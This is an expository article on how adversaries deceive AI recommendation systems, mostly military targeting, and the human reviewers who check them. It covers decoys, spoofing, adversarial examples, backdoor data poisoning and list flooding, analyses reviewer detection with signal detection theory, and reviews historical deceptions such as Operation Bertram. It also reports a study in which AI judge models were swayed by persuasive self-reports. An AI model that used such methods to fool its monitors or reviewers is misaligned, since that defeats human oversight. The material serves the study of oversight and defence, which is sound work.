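# Adversarial deception against AI recommendation systems and the limits of human review

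## How AI recommendations reach a human reviewer and how an adversary can steer them

A recommendation system is an AI system that selects or ranks items, called candidates, for human review. A candidate might be a possible military target, a product in an online shop, a suspicious patch on a medical scan or a line of program code. The reviewer is the person who must approve or reject a candidate before anything happens. Armed forces, hospitals, shops and software firms use these systems largely because they have more data than their staff could look through.

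An outside adversary may try to change what an AI system recommends by building false objects, sending false signals or tampering with data. Human review is the usual safeguard. How well it works depends on how often reviewers notice manipulated candidates, which depends first on what reaches them.

The steps are easiest to follow in military targeting, where doctrine divides the work into stages and the opponent has a strong incentive to interfere. In military writing, a decision-support system is software that advises a decision-maker but does not carry out the decision. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) sorts these systems by whether they describe a situation, predict what may happen or prescribe a course of action, and notes that many do more than one. An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without human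 intervention. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the two. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies an object, lethal force can follow at once, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person acts on it. The reviewer is therefore the last safeguard, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that reviewers who rely too heavily on the software may come to approve its recommendations passively.

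### From sensor to approval

Suppose an army is searching for mobile missile launchers, and a large truck is parked at the edge of a wood. This scenario is invented, but the steps that follow come from published descriptions of current systems.

First, sensors collect data. A drone films the truck, a satellite photographs it, a radar registers a large metal object and an antenna picks up radio traffic nearby. One US command drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer on the Pentagon's main targeting software from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

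Software then fuses the data by placing the streams on one map and linking reports that seem to concern the same object. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes the result as a continuously updated knowledge base, which can take in social media feeds and commercial data as well as military reports. Several faint signs become a single entry, such as a truck at a particular location with a radio active since morning.

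Next, a computer-vision model, a program trained on labelled images, classifies the object as a "missile launcher" and gives that label a confidence score. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* also describes this step. The score expresses how strongly the model favours the label, not a measured probability that the label is true. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco caution that classifiers can be wrong with high confidence. A yellow box appears around the truck on the operator's screen. In the US system that Nadibaidze and colleagues review, blue boxes mark no-strike zones.

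The reviewer now has to divide attention between the truck and other objects. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a case in which the software combines intercepted conversations, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked target list. Each entry includes a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to nearby civilians.

Several people may then review the entry. One validates the label. A targeting analyst selects the truck and asks for ways to strike it, and the software ranks the options. A legal officer and a commander weigh the result, and the commander approves or rejects it. Armed forces can shorten this sequence considerably. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reported after conversations with the software's maker that a force can automate the steps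 to the point where the operator approves a target and the system makes the remaining connections to the weapon. In trials, a soldier gave that approval on a phone or tablet.

The reviewer sees a row in a list, with a label, a score and perhaps a picture. Objects that scored too low do not appear, nor do most of the frames and reports behind the entry. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the system structures the decision before the human gets involved. The philosopher David Danks pointed out in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that some sensors do the first filtering themselves and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may no longer exist when someone wants to check it.

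### Where decoys, false signals and poisoned data enter

A decoy is a false object or activity made to pass for a real one. Finabel (2025), a European body for cooperation between armies, quotes US doctrine, which defines a decoy as "an imitation in any sense of a person, object, or phenomenon" intended to deceive. The deception is in place before any sensor records the scene. If the decoy is a plywood launcher, the camera works perfectly and records a real object built to look like a launcher. The reviewer sees the same imitation in the picture that the model analyzes, so both may well make the same mistake. This tendency of the AI and the reviewer to be wrong about the same candidates is called correlated error.

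A different kind of sensor gives the reviewer a better chance of spotting a plywood decoy, which has no warm engine and sends no radio messages. A careful adversary will try to fake those signs too, and the U.S. Army's *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), a field manual for planners, recommends such supporting details. According to the manual, deception becomes harder as the opponent gains more channels for checking the truth, but the opponent is more likely to believe the story if the deceiver controls more of those channels. Data fusion therefore helps the reviewer only while there are enough sources that the adversary hasn't compromised.

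Spoofing means sending false signals that a sensor or receiver accepts as genuine. The deception enters at the receiver, so an adversary can imitate a missile battery's radio traffic where no battery exists. A reviewer will usually see only a symbol on a map with a time beside it, which can't be judged by eye, so it is more useful to check whether another source agrees. A drone image of an empty clearing would be strong evidence against the signal, provided that a drone was there and someone looks at the image.

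The adversary can also alter a real object's appearance to create an adversarial example, an input changed so that a model misreads it, often with little change visible to a person. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classes this as an attack on a model already in use. Danks describes a turtle that a model classified as a rifle, and tape on a stop sign that led an autonomous car to drive through. Such tricks hardly affect people, so he recommends keeping a person involved wherever that person can look at the evidence.

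Opening the picture helps a reviewer catch false alarms more than missed targets. If a painted pattern makes the model label a school bus as a launcher, the reviewer will see a bus. But a launcher painted so that the model labels it as a bus never reaches the reviewer's list, so nobody opens its picture.

Data poisoning means trying to change a system's output by planting material in the data it learns from or looks up. An attacker can do this months before the truck arrives. Vassilev and colleagues separate targeted poisoning, which changes the result for a few chosen cases, from backdoor poisoning, in which the model learns to respond to a particular pattern that the attacker displays later. The sensors and the image on the day are then genuine. The reviewer may notice that a label does not fit its picture but cannot see why, or which other labels have the same fault. Planted material that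 the system only looks up is easier to inspect. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways's case, the reviewer could read the social media posts about unusual troop movements but could not tell from them whether a frightened resident or an intelligence service wrote them.

### What an adversary may want

The U.S. Army manual describes the enemy's sensors as only a conduit and the person with authority to decide as the target of deception. Filters sit between the two, and the manual defines them as points that combine information or bias it on its way. A recommendation system fits that definition closely. The manual also requires a deception plan to lead the decision-maker to do something or leave something undone, not just to believe something false.

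An adversary can insert a false candidate into the list so that the opponent wastes a missile on a plywood decoy or, far worse, strikes civilians. It can also hide a real candidate by suppressing the signs that give it away, or change the order of the list. If the real launcher drops from third place to three-hundredth, a reviewer with time for forty entries will never reach it, even though no entries are false or missing.

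Flooding the list with false candidates works even against a reviewer who makes no mistakes, because each one takes time to reject. The manual lists overloading the enemy's sensors with false indicators as a technique. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks on integrity, which make a system produce the outputs the attacker wants, from attacks on availability, which deprive users of timely and reliable service. Flooding reduces availability whether or not the reviewer accepts any of the false candidates.

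An adversary may also try to make reviewers distrust sound advice. The manual describes a cry-wolf effect, in which repeated false alarms dull the response to a real one. It also cites a case from early in the Second World War, when a German aircraft carrying genuine attack plans made a forced landing in Belgium. According to the manual, the authorities took the plans for a trick because they had been too easy to get. Researchers call the rejection of a machine's correct advice algorithm aversion, and an opponent known for good decoys can benefit from it even when it is using none.

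Unlike the adversary's other aims, hiding a target leaves the reviewer with nothing to approve or reject. Blanchard and Bruun observe that a system's mistake causes harm only if a person acts on it. That holds for a false target, but a launcher can stay hidden without anyone's approval. Suppose an area contains 1,000 vehicles, 12 of them launchers. The system forwards 40 candidates, including 9 of the launchers, and misses 3 that the enemy has disguised. A reviewer could judge all 40 candidates correctly and still miss those 3 launchers, because they are not on the list.

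To find them, somebody has to look beyond the list, by inspecting a sample of what the system discarded or by consulting a source the system did not process. Reviewers cannot check everything. A satellite company's chief technology officer told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of the firm's images. Reviewers also face deadlines. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in deliberate US air planning, staff lock the target list 36 hours before the missions begin, and later additions are difficult.

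Automation bias covers both following a machine's wrong advice and missing what the machine failed to flag. The term fits a person who could have checked the evidence but relied on the machine instead. A reviewer who receives only the machine's list has no evidence to check, and more training or vigilance will not provide it.

### Deception and ordinary error

A misidentified truck looks the same on the screen whether bad light or an enemy caused the mistake. Ordinary errors come from poor images or from conditions that the training data did not cover. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a classifier trained on winter or European scenes and then used to find tanks in a desert. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary inaccuracy out of their taxonomy, which covers failures that someone causes deliberately.

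This limits what a commander can learn from an accuracy figure. Average accuracy is the model's accuracy on each kind of case, weighted by how often that kind occurs. Suppose that a model labels 98 percent of 10,000 test images correctly, and that most of the 200 failures show vehicles under one type of netting. As long as that netting is rare, 98 percent is a fair forecast. An adversary that discovers the weakness will put the netting over every launcher it owns. The model has not changed, but its accuracy on those launchers is now close to zero. The test result is no longer a fair forecast because it reflects how often the netting appeared under ordinary conditions.

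Finding such a weakness takes work. Vassilev and colleagues classify attackers by how much they know about the model, from those who know everything to those who can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. An army can seldom query its enemy's software, though it can presumably observe which of its own vehicles draw fire. Danks argues that in defence the other side has the time and ability to prepare attacks, and often controls the ground on which the system must operate, and so rejects the argument that attacks there will be rare because they are laborious.

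Like the model's record, a reviewer's record on ordinary mistakes doesn't show how well they would detect deliberate deception. A reviewer may catch nine in ten of a system's ordinary mistakes, but nobody designed those mistakes to be convincing. A deceiver can choose a falsehood that the reviewer already expects. The U.S. Army manual advises this, on the principle that maintaining a belief is generally easier than changing one, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that operators accept outputs more readily when these match their expectations. If intelligence officers predicted a launcher in a particular wood, they will doubt a decoy there less than a random error somewhere else. Measuring performance under attack therefore requires a red team, people assigned to attack a system or organisation to test it.

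### The same structure in product ranking

The same process also occurs outside weapons systems, for example when a buyer for a chain of shops searches an online marketplace for electric kettles. The site collects clicks, sales, reviews and sellers' descriptions and combines them into a record for each product. A model estimates which products suit the search, and the site shows the buyer a ranked page with star ratings. The buyer then places an order or moves on.

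On a shopping site, a listing for a kettle that does not exist as described is a decoy. Automated accounts that imitate customers' clicks are a form of spoofing, and paid reviews poison the data behind the ranking. Like other adversaries, a seller may want to get a bad kettle onto the page, keep a rival's good one off it, or just rank higher. Dozens of near-identical listings exhaust the buyer's patience, and buyers who have seen through enough false praise may stop believing honest praise.

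The base rate is the share of all candidates that an adversary has manipulated. The detection rate is the share of manipulated candidates that a reviewer or detector flags as manipulated. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine candidates that the reviewer or detector wrongly flags. If a page shows 200 kettles and sellers have manipulated 10 of them, the base rate is 5 percent. A buyer who flags 8 of those 10, along with 19 of the 190 genuine ones, has a detection rate of 80 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent. Most of the 27 flagged kettles are genuine because genuine kettles far outnumber manipulated ones on the page.

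A detection rate means little without the false alarm rate, since a buyer who flags all 200 kettles as manipulated detects every manipulated one. Both rates count only the products on the page, so they miss a good kettle that a competitor's fake reviews pushed off it. An experiment that gives people a finished list and asks them to find the manipulated products therefore measures how well they catch insertions, but not omissions.

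## What detection theory predicts about human review

A buyer who flags more kettles will catch more of the manipulated ones but also reject more good ones. Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in psychology and statistics in the early 1950s, describes this tradeoff for any task in which someone has to tell two kinds of thing apart on uncertain evidence. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection among its uses.

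### Sensitivity and threshold

Suppose that each candidate gives the reviewer an impression of fakeness, somewhere on a scale. Decoys score higher than real launchers on average, but the scores overlap, because some decoys are excellent and some real launchers look odd. The reviewer chooses a point on the scale, the threshold, and rejects every candidate above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the average decoy and the average real launcher, in standard deviations. Its symbol is d′, and the formula is:

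d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve, so 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes about 1 and 16 percent becomes about −1. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell decoys from real launchers.

An article in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people trying to tell faces they have seen before from new ones. One recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16 percent of the new ones. The other recognises 98 percent of the old faces but claims to recognise half of the new ones. The second person gives fewer correct answers overall, 74 percent against 84. Yet both have a d′ of about 2, which means that their memories are equally good and the second person says yes more readily.

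A warning about decoys can make a reviewer reject more items without making decoys easier to recognise. Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023), in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, found this pattern when 353 students rated true and false tweets before and after playing either Tetris or an online game that teaches the tricks of disinformation. The disinformation game lowered belief in the true tweets almost as much as in the false ones, and its players became no better at telling them apart. But exercises that tell players whether each answer was right have improved discrimination, mainly by helping people recognise real news.

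*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar threshold shift in AI models that check other models' work. Five language models judged restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the customer's requirements. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of how carefully the recommending model had checked everything. When the evidence wasn't labeled with the restaurant it described, these accounts raised the rate of wrongful rejections from 39 to 60 percent, while d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7. The models caught nearly every error because they were always shown the review that exposed it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a threshold can move without much change in sensitivity, but weak evidence about well-hidden errors.

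### How the base rate changes the result

Suppose a system forwards 1,000 candidates, 950 of them real launchers and 50 of them decoys. The reviewer catches 60 percent of the decoys and wrongly rejects 10 percent of the real launchers, which gives a d′ of about 1.5. Then 20 decoys pass, and the army loses 95 real launchers from its list. Only 30 of the reviewer's 125 rejections, or 24 percent, are correct.

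If 500 of the 1,000 candidates are decoys and the reviewer works exactly as before, 86 percent of the rejections are correct. That percentage is higher only because there are more decoys to reject. More decoys also pass, 200 in total.

At the same d′, a more suspicious reviewer could catch 90 percent of the decoys but would also reject 40 percent of the real launchers.

| Decoys among 1,000 candidates | Threshold | Decoys that pass | Real launchers rejected | Share of rejections that are correct |
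|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | usual | 20 | 95 | 24% |
| 50 | suspicious | 5 | 380 | 11% |
| 500 | usual | 200 | 50 | 86% |
| 500 | suspicious | 50 | 200 | 69% |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure here. With 50 decoys among the 1,000 cases and the usual threshold, the reviewer decides 885 cases correctly, fewer than the 950 that someone would get right by approving the whole list without looking.

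The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what is at stake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for people who check AI-assisted work. Applied to decoys, it tells the reviewer to reject a candidate when the evidence is at least β* times as likely to come from a decoy as from a real launcher:

β* = (share of real launchers ÷ share of decoys) × (stake in a real launcher ÷ stake in a decoy)

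Each stake is the value of judging that kind of candidate correctly plus the harm of misjudging it. With 50 decoys among 1,000 candidates, the first ratio is 19. If the stakes are equal, the reviewer should reject a candidate only when the evidence favours a decoy by at least 19 to 1. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.5 who follows this rule will catch about 6 of the 50 decoys. The usual threshold in the table is best only if the stake in a decoy is 8.6 times the stake in a genuine candidate, which might be true for an army with few missiles. The reviewer needs to know the base rate of decoys to use the formula, but the adversary sets it and keeps it secret.

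### When the same decoys fool the AI and the reviewer

In these examples, every decoy on the list has already fooled the AI. Reviewers may do worse on such decoys than on decoys in general.

Suppose 100 decoys stand in an area, and the AI and the reviewer would each miss 40 of them. If their errors are independent, the reviewer misses 40 percent of the 40 decoys that the AI forwards, so 16 pass both. If the same decoys fool both, all 40 pass, and a reviewer who caught 60 of 100 decoys in a test would catch none of those the AI forwards. Between these cases, the share of all decoys that passes is 0.16 + 0.24ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of errors, so 28 percent pass when the correlation is 0.5.

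People and AI systems seem to find some of the same cases hard. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) used ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, to test an arrangement in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. The second person agreed with the AI 71 percent of the time when the AI was right and the first person wrong, but disagreed with it only 47 percent of the time when the AI was wrong and the first person right. The AI's answer cannot have influenced people who never saw it, so the likelier explanation is that all three had judged the same misleading material.

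The arrangement still raised accuracy by about 4.5 percentage points over ordinary AI advice, because the AI was right in 77 percent of cases. Accuracy rose by about 10 points when the AI was right and fell by about 12 when it was wrong. If those differences held, the advantage would disappear once the AI's accuracy fell to 53 percent. An adversary who has found a weakness may be able to push accuracy below that for the candidates it cares about. Berger and colleagues also studied mostly ordinary errors, and the overlap should be greater for a deliberate imitation such as the plywood launcher.

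Because of this overlap, a second source of evidence helps more than a second look at the same picture. Suppose a second reviewer, also with a d′ of 1.5, scores each candidate, and the army adds the two scores. This doubles the gap between the average scores of decoys and real launchers. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they partly cancel, and the spread grows only by a factor of √2, so the combined d′ is about 2.1. More generally, combining two equally good scores multiplies d′ by √(2 ÷ (1 + ρ)), where ρ is now the correlation between their errors. If ρ is 1, the second score adds nothing.

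If the errors of two people who look at the same picture have a correlation of 0.8, a figure chosen for illustration, adding the second person raises d′ only to 1.6. In the example with 50 decoys, with the false alarm rate still at 10 percent, the second look reduces the number of decoys that pass from 20 to 18. Using a thermal image instead, with the same d′ as the first look and independent errors, would reduce it to 9.

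The independent source can be weak. One with a d′ of 0.5 would catch only about 22 percent of the decoys on its own at that false alarm rate, but combined with the first reviewer's score, it helps about as much as the second look at the picture. It must be independent, however, and a heat image stops being independent once the adversary puts a heater inside the plywood decoy.

### How much time each candidate gets

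Getting other evidence takes time. Suppose an army has 30 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, or 240 reviewer-hours a day. Each candidate gets 14.4 minutes of review if there are 1,000 a day, but only 2.9 minutes if there are 5,000.

How much shorter reviews harm detection depends on what reviewers would have done with the extra minutes. If every minute brought new, independent evidence, d′ would grow with the square root of the time. Cutting the time to a fifth would then lower d′ from 1.5 to 0.7, and the detection rate from 60 to about 28 percent at the same false alarm rate. The loss would be small if reviewers only look at one photograph, because they have probably seen most of what it contains within a minute or two. Flooding a list therefore reduces detection most among careful reviewers, who would have used the time to call up radar records or ask for another drone flight.

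Reviewers could also keep to 14.4 minutes per candidate and leave 4,000 waiting. That keeps the detection rate from falling, but a mobile launcher may drive away before anyone approves it.

A two-stage review uses time better. Stanislaw and Todorov report that after radiologists discovered they often disagreed about the same X-rays, they were told to screen all images with a low threshold for suspicion, then re-examine the suspicious ones with a stricter threshold. In the example with 50 decoys, a first pass at the suspicious threshold would leave 425 candidates for closer study. The second stage helps most if it uses evidence that the first did not.

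Software can also save time by telling reviewers what to check. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for US food assistance. The simulation assumed that checking one discrepancy flagged by an AI takes 5 minutes, while searching one part of a case file without a flag takes 10. Choosing cases by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI flags. The simulation also assumed that the AI flags 80 percent of the errors visible in the file and that reviewers correct 80 percent of those they check, independently of one another, so staff who check every flag would correct about 64 percent of the visible errors. Income from a job that the applicant never mentioned does not appear in the file, so the AI cannot flag it. An adversary who knew which records the software compares would try to keep them consistent.

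### How many decoys, and which weakness

Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that China's armed forces train to disguise vehicles from cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data into an opponent's systems, and to swamp its computers with noise. Which of these methods works best depends on how the opponent reviews its candidates, and the best way to review them depends on what the deceiver does, which makes this a problem for game theory.

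To see how the number of decoys matters, suppose a defender has 20 launchers and the attacker has 20 missiles, each of which destroys whatever it is fired at. The attacker's reviewer again catches 60 percent of decoys and wrongly rejects 10 percent of launchers, and the attacker fires at random among the approved candidates. Without decoys, the attacker destroys 18 launchers. With 20 decoys it destroys about 14, with 60 about 9, and with 180 only 4. The first 20 decoys save about 4 launchers, while the last 120 save fewer than 5. A defender should stop adding decoys when the next one costs more than the protection it adds is worth. If the attacker has 100 missiles, it can hit all 90 candidates approved when there are 180 decoys, so it still destroys 18 launchers, and the decoys only use up missiles.

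The defender gains by being unpredictable about which weakness a decoy has, and the reviewer gains by being unpredictable about which one to check. Suppose the defender can fake a decoy's heat or its radio traffic, but not both, and the reviewer has time for only one check. A heat check catches 90 percent of decoys without a heater, and a radio check catches 60 percent of decoys without radio traffic. Neither check catches a decoy that fakes the signal being checked. If the reviewer always uses the heat check because it is better, the defender will put a heater in every decoy and the detection rate will fall to zero.

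The reviewer does best by choosing a check at random, using the heat check in 40 percent of cases and the radio check in 60 percent. This catches 36 percent of the decoys whichever sign the defender fakes. The heat check is the better one, but the reviewer uses it less often because the defender has more reason to prepare for it. The defender does best by faking heat on 60 percent of the decoys. A reviewer with time for both checks would catch at least 60 percent of the decoys, so the defender can gain more by flooding the list to prevent the second check than by improving the decoys.

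### When doubt serves better than a false belief

A deceiver who needs the opponent to take a specific action, such as firing at an empty wood, has to create a specific false belief. The story must then hold up on every channel the opponent can check. If it fails, the opponent may work out from the lie what the deceiver wanted to hide. The false belief can also lead the opponent to strike a place where civilians are. Corn (2026), in *Symposium on Cyber, International Law and Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, asks who is responsible when AI-made false signals cause such a strike, and finds that the law gives no clear answer.

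A deceiver who only wants to create doubt does not need a consistent false story. Geist and Blumenthal (2019) argue in *Military Deception* that AI could make creating doubt more powerful than persuading an enemy of something false, and that AI may therefore help those who hide more than those who search. They illustrate this "ambiguity-increasing" deception with a computer-generated picture that looks like a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. They suggest that an army might produce similar confusion in the field with decoys, fake radio traffic and odd arrangements of real equipment. They call the software that would plan this a "fog of war machine".

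Geist and Blumenthal's main argument is that the hiding side has better information, because it can study its own forces in full while the searching side has only noisy and possibly false data. Software that detects fakes needs genuine examples for comparison, and the hiding side can spoil those by adding artificial flaws to its real signals. Geist and Blumenthal do not expect data fusion to solve the problem, since any method of combining sensor data relies on assumptions that may be wrong.

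Ambiguity lowers d′ because decoys come to look more like launchers and launchers more like decoys. If d′ falls by half, from 1.5 to about 0.8, a reviewer with a false alarm rate of 10 percent catches 30 percent of the decoys instead of 60. At a d′ of 0, no threshold can distinguish decoys from launchers.

Whether the confusion protects the launchers depends on what the attacker does when in doubt. An attacker with plenty of missiles and few scruples can fire at everything, and Geist and Blumenthal accept that deception does not shield the defender from the strikes that land. Deception works far better against a cautious attacker, and the formula for the best threshold shows how much better. For the reviewer whose stake in a decoy is 8.6 times the stake in a launcher, raising the number of decoys from 50 to 500 while d′ stays at 1.5 makes it best to reject 74 percent of the real launchers.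 The added decoys protect those launchers by making the reviewer more doubtful of every target, even though no decoy is more convincing than before.

Doubt is also enough when the attacker needs near certainty. A country planning to destroy all of a rival's nuclear missiles at once must not miss any. If a reviewer has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting each of 20 real launchers, independently, the chance that all 20 stay on the list is 12 percent. This helps explain why Geist expects such machines to let nuclear deterrence hold, as Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* notes.

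The argument has weaker points. The hiding side knows its own forces but usually not the opponent's software. The method that produced the strange picture tests each attempt against a second program that tries to identify fakes, so an army would have to train its deception against a guess at the enemy's detector, which might be wrong. A scene that makes no sense also attracts attention. A reviewer who can't interpret it may send another drone, so the confusion lasts only if the next source is confusing too. Confusing every sensor for weeks while real launchers move about is much harder than producing one picture. Geist and Blumenthal offer no measurements of how analysts react to ambiguous scenes.

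Later work from RAND, the research institute where both worked, reaches the same conclusion. Burdette and colleagues (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, recommend that the US military use AI for deception, among other things. ScienceBlog's summary of their report, *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, adds a mathematical argument. Combining data from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, a kind for which no known method is fast in every case. This proves little about a particular battlefield, where a quick approximate answer may be good enough. The report's stronger argument is that even a superintelligent AI cannot analyse information it does not have.

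### Where real reviewers may depart from the theory

d′ is independent of the threshold only if the scores of both kinds of candidate follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the assumption of equal spread particularly doubtful, and decoys could easily violate it. Suppose the reviewer always catches five in nine decoys because they are crude, but the other four are perfect copies that the reviewer rejects as often as real launchers. At a false alarm rate of 10 percent, the detection rate is 60 percent, as before. But to catch 90 percent of these decoys, the reviewer would have to reject 78 percent of the real launchers, instead of the 40 percent predicted by assuming equal spreads. The two cases can't be distinguished from one pair of detection and false alarm rates. They can be distinguished by asking reviewers how sure they are of each answer, because the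 answers show how the two rates change together.

The calculations also keep the threshold fixed during a shift. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because they become less willing to reject items, not because they see less well. Rare decoys may have a similar effect on reviewers. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the design of AI support can also move the threshold, changing how much evidence people demand even when their accuracy looks the same.

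Reviewers may use different thresholds for different candidates because, as the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer described, people fit new evidence to what they already believe. Their decisions are also not independent, since a reviewer who has just found a decoy will look harder at the next truck. A deceiver could exploit this by placing a crude decoy beside a real launcher.

Finally, the calculations assume that useful evidence reaches the screen. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which treats human oversight as a detection task, distinguishes between whether the relevant signs are available in time and whether the person notices them. Poor training and lapses of attention affect whether the person notices them.

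## The historical record of military deception

Before AI, intelligence staffs did by hand much of what recommendation systems do now. They collected reports, worked out which ones concerned the same unit and told a commander what to expect. The historian Barton Whaley began the best-known attempt to count how often deception fooled them. The CIA's Deception Research Program later used a version of his collection that covered 232 engagements from 1914 to 1973.

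### Whaley's cases

The collection grew out of 168 operations that Whaley (1969), in *Stratagem*, drew from published histories. He recorded deception when one side acted to mislead the other, and surprise when the victim had not predicted a sudden military action. Defined this way, either can occur without the other. He included all 68 cases he could find of strategic surprise or deception, counting a case as strategic if it opened a war, a campaign or a major battle. He added 47 smaller, tactical examples and 53 operations with neither surprise nor deception.

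In *Tactical Military Deception*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, Van Vleet (1985) reanalysed these data and gave figures for a later set of 93 strategic cases.

| Set of cases | Surprise with deception | Surprise without deception |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic, 1914–1968 | 49 of 56 (88%) | 11 of 11 |
| Tactical, 1914–1968 | 25 of 28 (89%) | 19 of 19 |
| Strategic, extended to 1973 | 76 of 76 (100%) | 11 of 17 (65%) |

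The first two figures in the right-hand column are uninformative because those lists include operations without deception only if they produced surprise. Adding the 53 operations that had neither deception nor surprise lowers the tactical figure to 19 of 72, or 26 percent. But Whaley picked those operations as examples, and Van Vleet points out that the tactical lists are not random samples. A different choice of examples could make the gap between 89 and 26 percent much wider or narrower.

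The figures for surprise with deception have a different problem, which is that failed deceptions are hard to find. In a 2007 introduction, Whaley recalled that only six of his cases had come to him already labelled as deception. He found the others by looking closely for signs of deception whenever a source reported surprise. That is a good way to find forgotten successes, but it misses ruses that the enemy ignored, because those produced no surprise. If 40 failed strategic deceptions went unrecorded, the true rate of surprise would be 51 percent instead of 88. Successful deceptions that nobody revealed are missing too, which biases the rate the other way, though probably by less.

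The extended set has no failures at all, although the original had seven. Whoever revised the data must have recoded or dropped them.

Skeffington's *Military Deception in Focus* examined 40 historical battles chosen at random and found deception in 30 to 53 percent of them, compared with earlier estimates of more than 80 percent. The study measured how often armies tried deception, not how often it worked, but its lower figure suggests that Whaley's search method affected his results.

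Whaley also knew how each battle had ended when he judged whether the victim was surprised, and some of his judgments were generous. He counted all five of his Korean War cases as surprises, even though he suggested that in one of them, a mock landing at Kojo in 1952, the enemy may have understood the threat but responded too slowly. Surprise also has causes other than deception. Among operations whose starting time he knew, 53 percent of the surprise attacks began at night or at dawn, compared with 24 percent of the others.

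The data can't supply a detection rate, because a staff may suspect a trick and still be surprised by the date of the attack, or believe every decoy and happen to have its tanks in the right place. Whaley found more or less specific warnings in every case, so secrecy was never complete. Warnings are easier to recognise once the outcome is known, but the victims did usually have some evidence against the false story. He also found that experience in deceiving others gave little protection. The British, whom he considered masters of deception, went on expecting a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had cancelled it, persuaded by what Whaley calls a flimsy campaign.

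### Operation Bertram, 1942

In the autumn of 1942 the British Eighth Army was preparing to attack German and Italian forces at El Alamein in Egypt. The front ran only about 30 miles from the sea to a depression that vehicles could hardly cross, so the defenders knew roughly where the attack had to come. Operation Bertram was meant to mislead them about when the British would attack and at which end of the line.

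The British parked trucks in the open for weeks in the northern area from which their tanks would later advance. They kept the tanks in plain view far behind the front. Two nights before the attack, the tanks drove forward and took the trucks' places under canvas covers shaped like truck bodies. That same night, the British put dummy tanks where the real ones had been, so an analyst comparing photographs from before and after would have seen no change. They also put field guns under similar covers and stacked petrol cans along the walls of old trenches, where the shadows hid them from the air.

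In the south, the British built about 700 dummy supply stacks and a false water pipeline, which grew by about five miles a day and was still several days from completion when the battle began. They also sent false radio traffic to support the same story. *A History of Camouflage, Concealment and Deception* (Conley, 1988) reports that 2,000 men built dummies of 500 tanks, 800 guns and 2,000 vehicles, though other accounts put the number of dummy guns at 150.

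The defenders had some evidence against this story. The coast road and the railway were both in the north, which made the south an awkward place for a major attack. Shortly before the battle, a dust storm wrecked many of the dummies, and repairs took a night and a day. But from 18 October, five days before the attack, British fighters kept German reconnaissance aircraft away from the area, so the defenders had little chance to look again.

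Georg Stumme, who was commanding in Rommel's absence, thought the attack was still weeks away. Another German general, Wilhelm von Thoma, said after his capture that he had expected it in the south and had overestimated British strength by at least one armoured division. His account is weak evidence of what his staff believed before the battle, because he gave it as a prisoner. One of the two panzer divisions did stay in the south for about three days after the attack began, which fits his account. However, Rommel had divided them before he left, and the Germans had too little fuel to move them back and forth.

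As part of Bertram, the British set up well-camouflaged dummy guns at Munassib, then let the camouflage deteriorate so that the enemy would recognise them as dummies. After the battle had started, they replaced the dummies by night with real guns, which opened fire when Axis tanks attacked. The trap worked because enemy analysts had correctly judged the original guns to be false.

### The deception before Normandy, 1944

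Whaley describes the cover plan for the Allied landing in France as one deception inside another, so that the Germans could see through the outer story and still be wrong about the details. The outer plan, Bodyguard, concealed Allied strategy in Europe as a whole. Within it, Fortitude gave the Germans two false destinations, Norway and the Pas-de-Calais (the stretch of French coast nearest to England). Once the Normandy landing had begun, the story became that the landing was a diversion and that the main force would soon cross to the Pas-de-Calais.

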